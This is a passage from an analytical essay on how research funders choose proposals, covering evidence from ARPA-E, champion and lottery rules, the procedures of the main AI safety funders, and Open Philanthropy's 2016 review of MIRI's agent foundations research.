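The American energy research agency ARPA-E provides the most detailed evidence on individuals deciding which research to fund. It hires technical experts as programme directors for about three years, so that they have no long career there to protect by making safe choices. Each director designs a programme around a technical goal and collects outside reviews, but can ignore the scores. The agency's head makes the formal decision and almost always follows the director's advice.

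In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) studied 1,216 proposals submitted to ARPA-E from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%. (Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some companies with ARPA-E funding.) They measured how often programme directors overruled reviewers by comparing the winners with the proposals that would have won on average review score alone. For example, one battery programme funded 9 of 74 proposals, so any winner ranked below ninth was selected at the director's discretion.

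Of the projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were of this kind. The figure would have been nearer 69% if directors had ignored merit as the reviewers saw it. So the directors took account of the reviewers' opinions, or shared them, but they departed from the ranking more often than they followed it.

Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to prefer those on which reviewers disagreed, though this result weakened when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. A high top score improved a proposal's chances, and once Goldstein and Kearney accounted for that, a low bottom score did not reduce them. In effect, the directors often applied something like a champion rule. They were also more likely to fund proposals that reviewers had called "creative", even at the same average score.

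The directors' choices were related to the reviewers' marks for technical merit and likely impact, but had little or no relation to their marks for an applicant's qualifications. If this holds elsewhere, it would help capable outsiders. But the NIH reviewers in Forscher's experiment agreed more about applicants than about the significance of their proposals, so a panel's average may reflect reputation more than the idea.

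In interviews, directors gave reasons that a score can't reflect. They wanted a programme to include several approaches to the same goal. Kitcher makes the same case for dividing scientists among rival methods. An outside reviewer who sees only a few proposals can't judge whether one more battery design would add anything to the programme. Some directors also discounted reviewers who commented outside their expertise or marked everyone harshly.

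Goldstein and Kearney compared the outcomes of the 165 finished projects, using publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest such as private investment. Three-quarters had produced at least one of these. Projects that directors had funded despite low average scores were 4 percentage points more likely to have done so than the others, but the margin of error runs from about 10 points less likely to 18 points more likely. That range is too wide to show that these projects did equally well, though it does suggest they didn't do dramatically worse. Projects that one reviewer had scored very low were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, which may mean that harsh reviewers were sometimes right. But this was one of 15 comparisons, so the difference could be chance.

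The comparison has a more basic limit, because nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that directors passed over would have turned out. If the rescued projects did perform as well as the rest, directors may be good at finding the best of the low-scoring proposals. But the scores also may not have predicted results at all, in which case a director choosing at random from the low scorers would have done just as well. Either explanation would account for Goldstein and Kearney's finding that scores had no consistent relation to results among funded projects.

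The study also ended too early to show whether the agency had achieved its purpose of transforming the energy system. The oldest projects had begun only six years earlier, and such a change would take decades to become visible.

### Looking for the lone supporter

Funders have begun to adopt champion rules, which let a single reviewer secure funding for a proposal. Wang describes the longest-running example. Since 2017, each reviewer for the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has had one vote per round that guarantees a proposal funding. The US National Science Foundation described a similar idea in 2023 and proposes trials in its 2027 budget request. Such votes could change many decisions. In four sections of a Swiss funding call, at least one reviewer scored 53 of the 239 unfunded proposals above the funding line.

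There is less evidence about what these votes achieve. In a 2026 study of the Danish scheme, Carter Bloch and colleagues used interviews and surveys to learn how grantees thought about risk, but did not compare the scheme's results with those of another rule. In an earlier study, Adrian Barnett and colleagues found no sign that proposals on which reviewers disagreed went on to earn more citations. But that study covered only the 227 of 2,063 proposals that won funding, so it would have missed most proposals with one enthusiast and several sceptics.

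In his own study, Wang avoids this problem by using ICLR, where the scores of rejected papers are public and many of those papers later appeared elsewhere. He took 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024, leaving the 2020 conference out of the main analysis because it used a cruder scoring scale. He then imagined that the conference could accept a few more papers each year, up to 10% of the number it had already accepted, and compared several ways to choose them.

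Wang compared several rules for choosing among the rejected papers with a lottery among all of them. The first rule was to continue down the existing list by average score. The second was to take the papers with the highest single score, and the third was to take those with the widest disagreement between reviewers. The rule closest to a golden ticket was to take papers whose top score was far above their second-highest, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. Wang measured each paper's success by its citation percentile two years later among all of that year's submissions.

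| Rule for choosing the extra papers | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Widest disagreement | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Lone strong supporter | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Selecting papers by average score worked best, and selecting those with a lone supporter did about as well as choosing at random. The gain from selecting by the highest single score is weak evidence for relying on champions, because a paper with a very high top score usually has a good average too. When Wang removed the part of the top score that the average could predict, the gain disappeared. He also matched papers from the same year with identical averages and the same number of reviewers, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it above the acceptance line. In the 698 pairs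 whose citations he could trace, the difference was 0.2 points, or effectively zero.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a lone high score contains information that averaging loses. It is weaker evidence against golden tickets themselves, for several reasons, most of which Wang acknowledges. No reviewer in his data used a ticket. A reviewer with only one ticket might save it for a paper she has special knowledge of, whereas giving one paper a high score doesn't stop her from giving another paper one too. The scores may also include changes that reviewers made after seeing one another's opinions, when an early enthusiast might have lowered her score.

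The sample has its own selection problem because it includes only rejected papers. ICLR's area chairs could already accept a paper because one reviewer had argued for it persuasively, so the lone supporters in the sample were those who had failed to convince the chair. A golden ticket would presumably also help supporters whose arguments were good enough to win anyway.

The measure of success matters most. Malenko's argument for champions depends on rare, enormous successes, but Wang measured the average percentile. A percentile can't go above 100, so the most influential paper of the decade counts barely more than one that just made the top 1%. If nine of a rule's ten choices landed at the 35th percentile and the tenth founded a new field, the average would be about 41. A rule that picked ten papers at the 45th percentile would score higher. Wang says that his result for the average doesn't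 settle what happens among the rare successes.

Two years is also a short time to judge unusual work. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, novel papers took longer to gain recognition, and Social Science Space reports that moderately novel ones needed at least nine years before they were more likely than others to become highly cited. Wang also counted citations over three years, though that may still be too short and was possible only for conferences up to 2022. Over three years, the average score beat a lottery by a larger margin, 11.1 points, and the lone-supporter rule still did about as well as a lottery.

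Wang could find citation records for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. The two main rules kept the same order when he filled the gaps with three different guesses, but he can't rule out that the missing papers were the ones a lone supporter had been right about. The claim that the lone-supporter rule matches a lottery holds only within a margin of five points, which he chose after seeing preliminary results, and it fails when there are half as many extra places.

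### Drawing lots near the funding line

Wang's lottery drew from every rejected paper, including the hopeless ones. The Health Research Council of New Zealand runs one of its schemes as a lottery only among applications that have passed peer review, and Wang cites a survey in which its applicants favoured the method by about two to one. This shows that applicants can accept a lottery, but not that a lottery funds better research.

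The best argument for a partial lottery is that rankings near the funding line are mostly noise. Nicholas Graves and colleagues simulated how an Australian funder's decisions would have changed with different reviewers. They found that 59% of its 620 funded grants would sometimes have been rejected, and that only 9% of all 2,705 applications would always have been funded.

Scores also seem to be weak predictors of how funded work turns out. Researchers looked at 6,873 grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute and checked which had led to a paper in the most-cited tenth. If one grant that had was paired with one that had not, the review panel would have ranked the successful one higher about 52% of the time. Other studies have found a somewhat stronger relation. All of these studies make scores look less useful than they are, because the funder had already rejected the low-scoring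 proposals.

A temporary increase in federal stimulus money after the 2008 financial crisis let the same institute fund 165 grants that it would normally have rejected, alongside 458 that had qualified in the usual way. The extra grants were shorter and smaller, but Wang reports that their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of the others. This suggests that many of the proposals just below the funding line were about as good an investment as those above it. It doesn't show that the ranking was worthless, because the institute hadn't chosen the extra grants at random from the rejected proposals.

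## How AI safety funders decide

The main AI safety funders all rely on somebody's judgement, and differ mainly in how many people have to agree. On Manifund, a funding website, a regrantor can back a project alone. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one enthusiastic adviser out of several is often enough. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing in 2026, used its managers' average score. At Coefficient Giving, the person investigating a grant has to convince more senior staff. None of the main funders seems to use a lottery, even to choose among proposals close to its funding line.

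| Funder | Who looks first | Who can say yes | What one strong supporter can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | A grant investigator | Senior staff, then a funding partner | Try to persuade the senior staff |
| Long-Term Future Fund | One fund manager | The managers, by average score | Raise the average |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | "Speculators", who make early grants | The donor, guided by recommenders | Often get the project funded |
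| Manifund | Any regrantor who notices the proposal | Any regrantor, within a budget | Fund it |
| FAR.AI | An expert who nominates the researcher | FAR.AI | Get the researcher considered |
| Alignment Project | The AI Security Institute | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | Argue for it in review |

### The case for few sign-offs

In a 2016 essay, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued for hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of occasional enormous successes. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, the heiress who paid for much of the research behind the contraceptive pill. A funder that insisted on strong evidence or expert agreement would probably have missed such a chance.

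Karnofsky also thought that as few people as possible should set strategy and make decisions. He argued that a compromise among many people with different views will probably be defensible but is unlikely to be extraordinary. The best bets often depend on knowledge that their supporters can't fully pass on to others. He would rather have people pursue the ideas that excite them and let the better ideas win support as results come in.

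Karnofsky's argument resembles Malenko's for the champion rule, but it doesn't explain how to recognise a person with unusual insight. He knew that hits-based giving could look like overconfidence, so he suggested checking how hard the funder had worked to understand the subject and how openly it admitted its doubts. Both are good signs of a conscientious funder, but such a funder can still be wrong.

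Karnofsky's *Projects, People and Processes* (2017) asks how a few donors can find many grants that they understand well enough to feel good about. Suppose they want to fund research into malaria treatments. They can listen to a programme officer's argument for each project, choose an officer they trust and defer to her, or set up a process such as scoring by outside experts. Most of the organisations he had seen used some combination of the three.

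Open Philanthropy also combined individual discretion with review by others. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, a programme officer could make up to 10% of her grants at her own discretion, with a much shorter approval process and some basic checks for risks to the organisation. For the rest, she had to satisfy the decision-makers to varying degrees.

Open Philanthropy set up a $5 million fund for Carl Shulman, a researcher who had advised it, to give away at his own discretion. This was an experiment in individual judgement, but Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published an assessment of the results. A useful assessment would need a comparison. For example, staff could have scored Shulman's choices without knowing he had picked them, then checked years later how the grants they would have refused turned out.

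### Persuading the people above

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is much larger than it was when Karnofsky wrote. Its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The advertisement is for junior grantmakers who will help lead investigations, so one of the first people to judge a proposal may be a trainee working with a mentor.

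For years, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to find most grant opportunities through its own searching and networking, and to fund very few unsolicited proposals. It also ran programmes that people could apply to. Its current call for technical safety proposals starts with an expression of interest, and Coefficient Giving sets out what it wants in each research area. Its call for AI governance work also starts with a short form, which it can share with more than 20 other donors if the applicant agrees.

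The investigator's job is to build a case for the grant. Some of Coefficient Giving's teams have a stage called "Strong Interest", in which senior staff must approve an early write-up before the investigator seeks conditional approval. Coefficient Giving says this avoids asking applicants for detailed information when a grant is unlikely. Teams sometimes skip the stage, most often for people who have already sent a proposal through an open call or for renewals of about the same size. Staff finally recommend the grant to a funding partner, which makes its own legal checks and formally decides, according to Open Philanthropy's 2024 description of the process.

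This process is close to Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level. If the investigator, the senior staff and the partner each approved 80% of what reached them, independently, about half of all proposals would get through. An unusual proposal probably faces its main risk earlier, because an investigator who knows her superiors' tastes may not write up something she expects them to refuse, and nobody would record that as a rejection.

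A donor's tastes also affect what gets funded. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders* claims that Moskovitz has ruled out funding some areas, including governance groups willing to work with the political right. It accepts that he needn't fund work he doesn't want to defend, but asks the staff to publish a list of the grants they would otherwise recommend, so that other donors could fund them.

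Coefficient Giving can allow people a lot of freedom once it has chosen them. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it wrote that many of its favourite grants gave "no-strings-attached support" to a person who was already outstanding at something the field needed. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute treats its biologists similarly. This kind of support suits an unconventional programme better than annual targets would, but it is less help to someone whose ability isn't yet visible.

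A newer call, for people who want to start AI safety organisations, has a shorter application process. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, promising candidates are invited to submit a proposal, and the strongest may go straight to a short pitch meeting, followed by a rapid decision. Initial grants run from $200,000 to $2 million. Founders don't need to have set up a legal entity, and they may propose ideas that aren't on the funder's list. Some submissions will get no reply, and an automatic filter removes those that aren't directly about catastrophic risk from AI or that appear to be written by AI. A project whose link to catastrophe takes some explaining could therefore be filtered out before anyone has considered it.

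### An average score and an early bet on videos

Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers also work on the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, which has a similar procedure. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* explains that one manager, the principal investigator, writes an assessment of each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers are then invited to read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score is above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Other reviewers then check approved applications on matters such as charity law, and almost all pass.

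If the investigator gives a proposal the maximum score of 5 and two colleagues each give it 1, the average is 2.3 and the proposal fails, while a proposal that all three score at 3 passes. This rule fits poorly with the fund's claim to practise hits-based giving. But the colleagues read the investigator's assessment before scoring, so a persuasive investigator may have more than a third of the influence over the decision, whether for or against the proposal. Applicants have no say in who investigates their proposal.

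Committees like this can still take a chance on unusual projects. The Long-Term Future Fund was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders were sceptical of technical communication outside academic papers and dense blog posts. ARM Fund says the managers also valued what they would learn from funding the videos. They now consider this one of their better grants, because Miles has reached hundreds of thousands of people with accurate information.

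The fund chose this example itself, and funders naturally remember their successes. This success is also easier to see than most, because anyone can count a video's viewers within a year, though not how much the video reduces risk. A programme like Kosoy's may have nothing comparable to count for a decade. But the case shows that a committee can back a project the rest of the field doubts, if its members share an unusual taste.

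In all, the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), so the average was around $42,000. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), by one of the outgoing managers, gives several reasons for closing the fund. Other funders now make many grants in the same areas, and the managers have other work that they think matters more. The fund also belongs to a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and some of the grants that most excited this manager, including grants to individuals and companies, were legally complex or risky for the charity's reputation. Over time, the manager began to avoid proposals that the charity would find hard to handle. A committee can therefore reject an unusual proposal from a lone researcher even when all its members like the idea.

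The fund had relied mostly on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations. The manager thinks full-time grantmakers seldom gain the deep knowledge needed to back an overlooked or "low status" idea with conviction. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has opted for full-time staff, partly because they can answer applicants quickly. A researcher who waits months for a decision may take a safer job. The new fund expects most grants to be below $150,000. It keeps applications open and argues that some of its best grants will go to projects it wouldn't have thought to ask for.

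Nobody has compared committees with individual experts as judges. The outgoing managers chose not to hand over the old fund's name, because they thought its record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. If they were right, how the scores were averaged may have mattered less than who gave them.

### When one recommender is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on grants that it expects to total $20–40 million in 2026. The first judges in its method, the S-Process, are trusted individuals called speculators, who can each approve early grants from a budget. Only applications that receive one of these grants are guaranteed a place in the main round. The fund says that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Most applicants who don't receive one are never evaluated, so the share of all applicants who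 receive one is lower.

Recommenders judge the applications next. The main track has six of them, and two smaller tracks, on freedom and fairness, have three each. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has an early grant. They can also consider applications without one, but rarely do.

Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant to show how valuable the next dollar would be. The curve can start high and fall, because a researcher's first $50,000 may pay her rent while her fifth $50,000 buys very little. Tallinn draws similar curves for how much he wants to defer to each recommender, and software works out where the money would go. Recommenders then discuss the results and revise their curves, using a chart of where they disagree most. In the 2024 round, Tallinn could make some final adjustments.

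One recommender's support can be enough to get a proposal funded, because the process doesn't average the recommenders' judgments. As a simplified example, suppose Tallinn gives three recommenders $100,000 each to direct. One thinks a strange proposal is the best of all, and the other two think it's worthless. The proposal can still get the first recommender's $100,000, whereas a panel that ranked proposals by average score might give it nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) that the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that every recommender is excited about.

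The same round included an artificial recommender whose curves were the equal-weighted average of everyone's. Of the 80 grants listed, 36 got their entire recommendation from a single track and nothing from this average. One was $103,000 for Eisenstat Research Directions, a small project with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as one of its receiving charities. Only the freedom track supported it. The comparison is loose because the average recommender directed less than a tenth of the money. It may also have given nothing to some popular projects because other recommenders had already funded them.

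A recommender who dislikes a grant can publicly disown it but cannot veto it. Two recommenders publicly disowned a grant to the Charter Cities Institute.

Speculators can also commit money that recommenders would not. An Australian philosophy laboratory received an early grant of $480,000 and kept all of it, although the recommenders later suggested $32,000. But speculators get money back in their budgets when recommenders agree with them, according to a commenter on *An Opinionated Review* who was familiar with the software. This gives them some reason to guess what others will like, which is the problem Yudkowsky saw in venture capital.

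The main obstacle for independent researchers is that they need a fiscal sponsor, a charity that agrees to receive the money on their behalf. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can't recommend a grant to an individual without one, and the researcher needs the sponsor's agreement before applying. The same commenter counted about four individuals among the winners of one recent round.

A new platform, Lightcone Commons, is extending the S-Process to other donors, including Moskovitz. Evaluators rank projects, and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each one. If several donors want the same project, they split the cost. *Closing the LTFF* expects the first round to distribute $15–25 million, partly from the old fund's remaining money, and to accept individuals without charitable status.

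### A regrantor who deferred

Manifund comes closest to having a single judge. In 2024 Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave $25,000 from his Manifund regranting budget to PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he explained that it supports speculative basic research, some of it unlikely to succeed. He thought this research could be critical if alignment turned out to be harder than he expected, and that large funders had moved away from it.

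Kidd also admitted that he lacked the knowledge to judge this kind of work and preferred to rely on experts. He trusted PIBBSS to provide that expertise because of some past participants' work and people he knew there. He gave the smallest amount the project had asked for, so that other donors would have time to consider it. He mainly worried that PIBBSS might be drifting towards mainstream interpretability, and he urged it to "embrace the weird".

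PIBBSS's leaders partly disagreed. Nora Ammann, who had led it until that summer, wrote that she hadn't been entirely happy with its research output in the first two years. She had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because no experiments guided them. Lucas Teixeira, the research director, also favoured quick tests on existing AI systems. When another researcher asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, Teixeira thought it would.

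Kidd's grant is a good example of how one person can sustain a neglected kind of research without claiming to understand it. Kidd left PIBBSS and its mentors to make the difficult judgement of whether an unusual applicant should get any of the money. PIBBSS chose its longer-term affiliates partly according to the research tastes of Teixeira and his team. For its summer fellowship, it used a selection committee and left the final choice to mentors.

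A regrantor also has to notice a proposal before he can fund it. No regrantor is obliged to read the proposals on Manifund, and *An Opinionated Review* estimated from a rough look that about two-thirds of the open ones were unfunded. A Manifund employee replied that the bar for funding was not very different from other funders', but agreed that regrantors were less active than he would like. Regrantors make many of their grants in the last months of the year, so a proposal's chances may depend on when it is posted. Kosoy's request, which received no funding and no comments, may have gone unnoticed.

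### Nominations, programme directors and panels

FAR.AI, a nonprofit safety research organisation, leaves the first judgement to outside experts. Its page *Grantmaking* says that it can consider only researchers nominated by experts with strong track records, because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more. A researcher whom no established expert knows therefore can't be considered, however good her proposal is. FAR.AI has $12 million from Open Philanthropy for the programme and plans public calls later. The programme is open to independent researchers. The four grants on the page all went to people at universities, but four are too few to show a bias.

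Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives individuals a different kind of authority. Like ARPA-E in the United States, it hires programme directors to choose a technical goal and build a set of projects around it. Its Safeguarded AI programme grew out of programme director David Dalrymple's ideas about AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. A director can support research that most of the field doubts, but because the money is for the director's chosen goal, researchers with equally strange ideas outside that goal have to find another funder.

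The Alignment Project, which ARIA helps fund, works more like an ordinary science panel. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round. It assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, then shortlisted 101. Its staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants.

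About 59% of the shortlisted proposals succeeded, compared with at most 7.5% of all applications. Roughly seven in eight applicants were eliminated before the reviewers read a full proposal, and if the round had many false rejections, most of them probably happened at that stage. An unfamiliar research programme might score well on innovation but badly on feasibility or actionability, and the institute doesn't say how it weighed these criteria against each other.

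The winners cover subjects such as economics, cognitive science and learning theory, the field Kosoy's agenda draws on. This shows that a committee can fund work outside mainstream machine learning. But the three projects the institute chose to describe come from a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers, and from senior professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. These three can't represent all 60 winners, but they bring to mind the Japanese finding that competitive grants were associated with more novelty only among high-status scientists.

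### Rubrics and credentials

Applicants often learn little from a rejection. In 2025 the head of a Washington policy group that several of these funders had turned down complained that they had no written scoring rubrics. His rejection letters contained no scores, so he couldn't tell what would have been good enough. He wanted funders to publish their criteria, assign points to each, and explain in writing whenever they overruled the total score. Otherwise, he argued, grantmakers with research backgrounds would drift towards funding research.

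One fund manager said that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria, which was an exaggeration, since many government programmes and foundations have them. Another said that a grant's cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate that he mostly had to make qualitative guesses. A third grantmaker feared that applicants would chase the targets set by formal criteria, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with officials.

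The complaint came from a disappointed applicant and concerned advocacy, where a funder can at least count meetings and bills. A theory of agency would be harder to score. NIH reviewers disagreed about the same proposals even though they shared criteria. But a rejected researcher could learn from even a crude rubric whether the funder doubted her mathematics or its relevance, which call for different replies.

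*An Opinionated Review* complains that Coefficient Giving leans on credentials. It suggests that Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, may do the same, since Schmidt concentrates on academics. The review also criticises Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, for publishing too little to show whether its judgement is good. A Longview grantmaker agreed that there wasn't much public evidence, and offered to share more with people who were strongly considering giving over $100,000 or advising someone who might.

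Funders would find it hard to satisfy both critics. The first wants decisions that an outsider can check. Publications and past jobs are among the easiest things to check, so a rubric could make funders rely on credentials even more. The second wants judges with deeper insight, whose reasons an outsider may be unable to follow. If judges gave an overall verdict before filling in the rubric, a funder could at least look for proposals where the verdict differed from the rubric's result.

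### Looking back at old grants

The best-known outside check on these decisions is a small review from 2021, in which Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, looked up what had come of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from 2018 and 2019. He searched the web and the main community forums for each recipient and rated each grant's outcome against what he thought the fund could have expected. He deliberately kept the searches brief, and left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

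Of the other 23, he judged that 11 had done at least as well as expected and 6 had done worse. He found too little information to judge the remaining 6. The share that met expectations was therefore between 48% and 74%, depending on how those 6 turned out. Some recipients had little presence online, so they may have done work that he couldn't find.

These ratings are reasonable evidence that the fund's early grants weren't mostly wasted, but much weaker evidence about whether the managers chose well. One person made the ratings, and he had no rejected applicants to compare with the winners. A grant can also meet expectations by producing the promised paper without making anyone safer. The most important question for a hits-based fund is whether one or two grants were enormously valuable, and readers can't tell that from a count of successes.

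The fund said in 2023 that it was working on further evaluations, mostly with outside groups, but it doesn't appear to have published a full account of the results. Its successor promises quarterly reports with some assessment of impact. These reports would be more informative if the new fund also tracked a sample of the applicants it rejected.

### Judges who know the applicants

Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* requires investigators to tell decision-makers about any relationship that might matter before a grant is approved. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally stopped including these disclosures in its public write-ups, so outsiders now have to trust that the internal check works.

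In the S-Process, recommenders declare possible conflicts of interest at the start, and their colleagues vote on whether they should stand aside. On Manifund, regrantors declare their own conflicts. Kidd reported none, though he said he based his grant partly on respect for people at PIBBSS, which, like MATS, trains safety researchers. Few would call that improper, but relying on personal respect puts an applicant whom no regrantor has met at a disadvantage.

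Grantmakers can also have conflicts of interest. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), started Lightcone Commons, through which much of the fund's last money will pass. Lightcone agreed to waive its 5% fee on that money. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF* approved of the waiver but was more concerned that many recipients would probably be friends and former colleagues of the people choosing them. He thought this was inevitable, and acceptable if people recognised it.

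Funders also support one another. In its 2024 round the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $530,000 for the ARM Fund, $522,000 for Longview, $90,000 for Manifund and $513,500 for Habryka's organisation. Open Philanthropy paid for FAR.AI's grants. The Long-Term Future Fund has passed nearly all its applications, with the applicants' permission, to Lightcone Commons, where some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers will help judge them again.

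When funders share applications, a lone researcher gets more chances with less paperwork. But in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, the advantage of having many funders depends on them making different mistakes. If the same few people advise several funders, four rejections may reflect only one or two independent opinions.

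## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, 2016 to 2020

Funders usually keep their reviews and reasons private, so outsiders can seldom check their decisions. For its 2016 review of MIRI, however, Open Philanthropy published many of the reviews and a long account of its decision, and MIRI published what its leaders had expected the reviewers to say. The work under review included an early draft by Kosoy. From 2016 to 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended about $14.6 million in general support for MIRI, although it never said that it found the research itself convincing.

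### The mathematics under review

The review dealt with a part of agent foundations that MIRI called highly reliable agent design. The goal of this work is to describe good reasoning and decision-making so completely that designers would know why their AI system works. One of its problems is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about conclusions that a reasoner could work out but hasn't had time to. Ordinary probability theory handles missing facts well, but it handles this kind of uncertainty badly. For example, nobody has calculated the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, and most people would give a one-in-ten chance that it is a 7. But the definition of π determines the digit, so the standard theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1.

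Another problem is how a program could trust its successors. Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after proving that version safe, and the new version must follow the same rule. The program then has to trust proofs that its successor will find using much the same logic. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logical system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't easily justify that trust.

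Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that he didn't expect practical AI systems to be based on logic. He used logic because mathematicians have developed it well, and because it offers a simple setting for studying reasoners that can't work everything out. He doubted that people could make a very capable system's reasoning reliable without understanding the principles behind it.

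### Twelve reviewers and a hundred hours

Nick Beckstead, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, led the investigation. MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. The results were a theorem-proving paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a paper called *Inductive Coherence*, a paper on online learning (making predictions in sequence and learning from each outcome), Kosoy's unfinished draft, and an unpublished result called logical induction. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what additional researchers might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, one of its advisers.

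The other three technical advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two advisers reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Each paper had two outside reviewers except the theorem-proving paper, which had one because qualified people were hard to find.

Beckstead asked the outside reviewers questions he thought they could answer, such as whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new and how hard it was to get them. He asked the advisers how much progress the papers made on MIRI's agenda, and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, especially its relevance to safety. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss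 their impressions.

Few applicants get this much attention, and a fund with hundreds of proposals couldn't provide it. But the review had a large gap, because no outside reviewer saw logical induction, which MIRI thought was more impressive than its older work. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation.

### The verdict and the $500,000

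The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from the theorem-proving paper. Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

That is a harsh judgement on work with seven authors, even though MIRI had submitted only a sample of its output. However, it concerns technical productivity, and a productive student might never have chosen these problems. The advisers generally didn't think that solving them would be crucial for reducing risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called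 its conclusion about relevance "particularly tentative", because some advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable if researchers pursued them effectively.

MIRI could have used about $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy thought it could argue for any amount from zero to $1.5 million. It chose $500,000 for one year, partly because it wanted the size of the grant to accurately signal its attitude to MIRI.

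It gave several reasons for paying anything at all:

- It doubted its own verdict, since so few people were clearly qualified to assess the work.
- Traditional funders were less likely to support MIRI than most other research Open Philanthropy could choose.
- The grant might bring more people into AI safety, and a group unusually pessimistic about standard approaches could notice ways they might fail.
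- MIRI had recently started a machine learning agenda, so its research might improve.
- It had written publicly and in depth about giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when few others paid the problem much attention.
- Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought they deserved compensation.

Part of the $500,000 rewarded past work and part paid for MIRI's time, so the amount doesn't measure what Open Philanthropy thought the mathematics was worth. Open Philanthropy also had reservations unrelated to the proofs. It thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole problem.

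Christiano had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the work better, but his earlier association with MIRI may also have influenced him. One adviser's views aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. In Boudreau's experiment with medical proposals, the evaluators closest to a subject were harsher, but they didn't know whose work they were reading.

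### Soares's predictions and the published reviews

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict their verdicts. Soares estimated the probabilities that outside reviewers would judge each paper "good", "meh" or "bad", and warned that he hadn't thought very hard about the numbers. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) lets readers check most of these predictions.

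| Work | Good | Meh | Bad | Outside reviewers' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem-proving paper | 10% | 65% | 25% | An important step that few people could have taken |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One found it uninteresting, the other was not very impressed |
| Online-learning paper | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both found the approach straightforward and the proofs unsatisfactory |
| Kosoy's draft | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed, according to Open Philanthropy, which didn't publish them |

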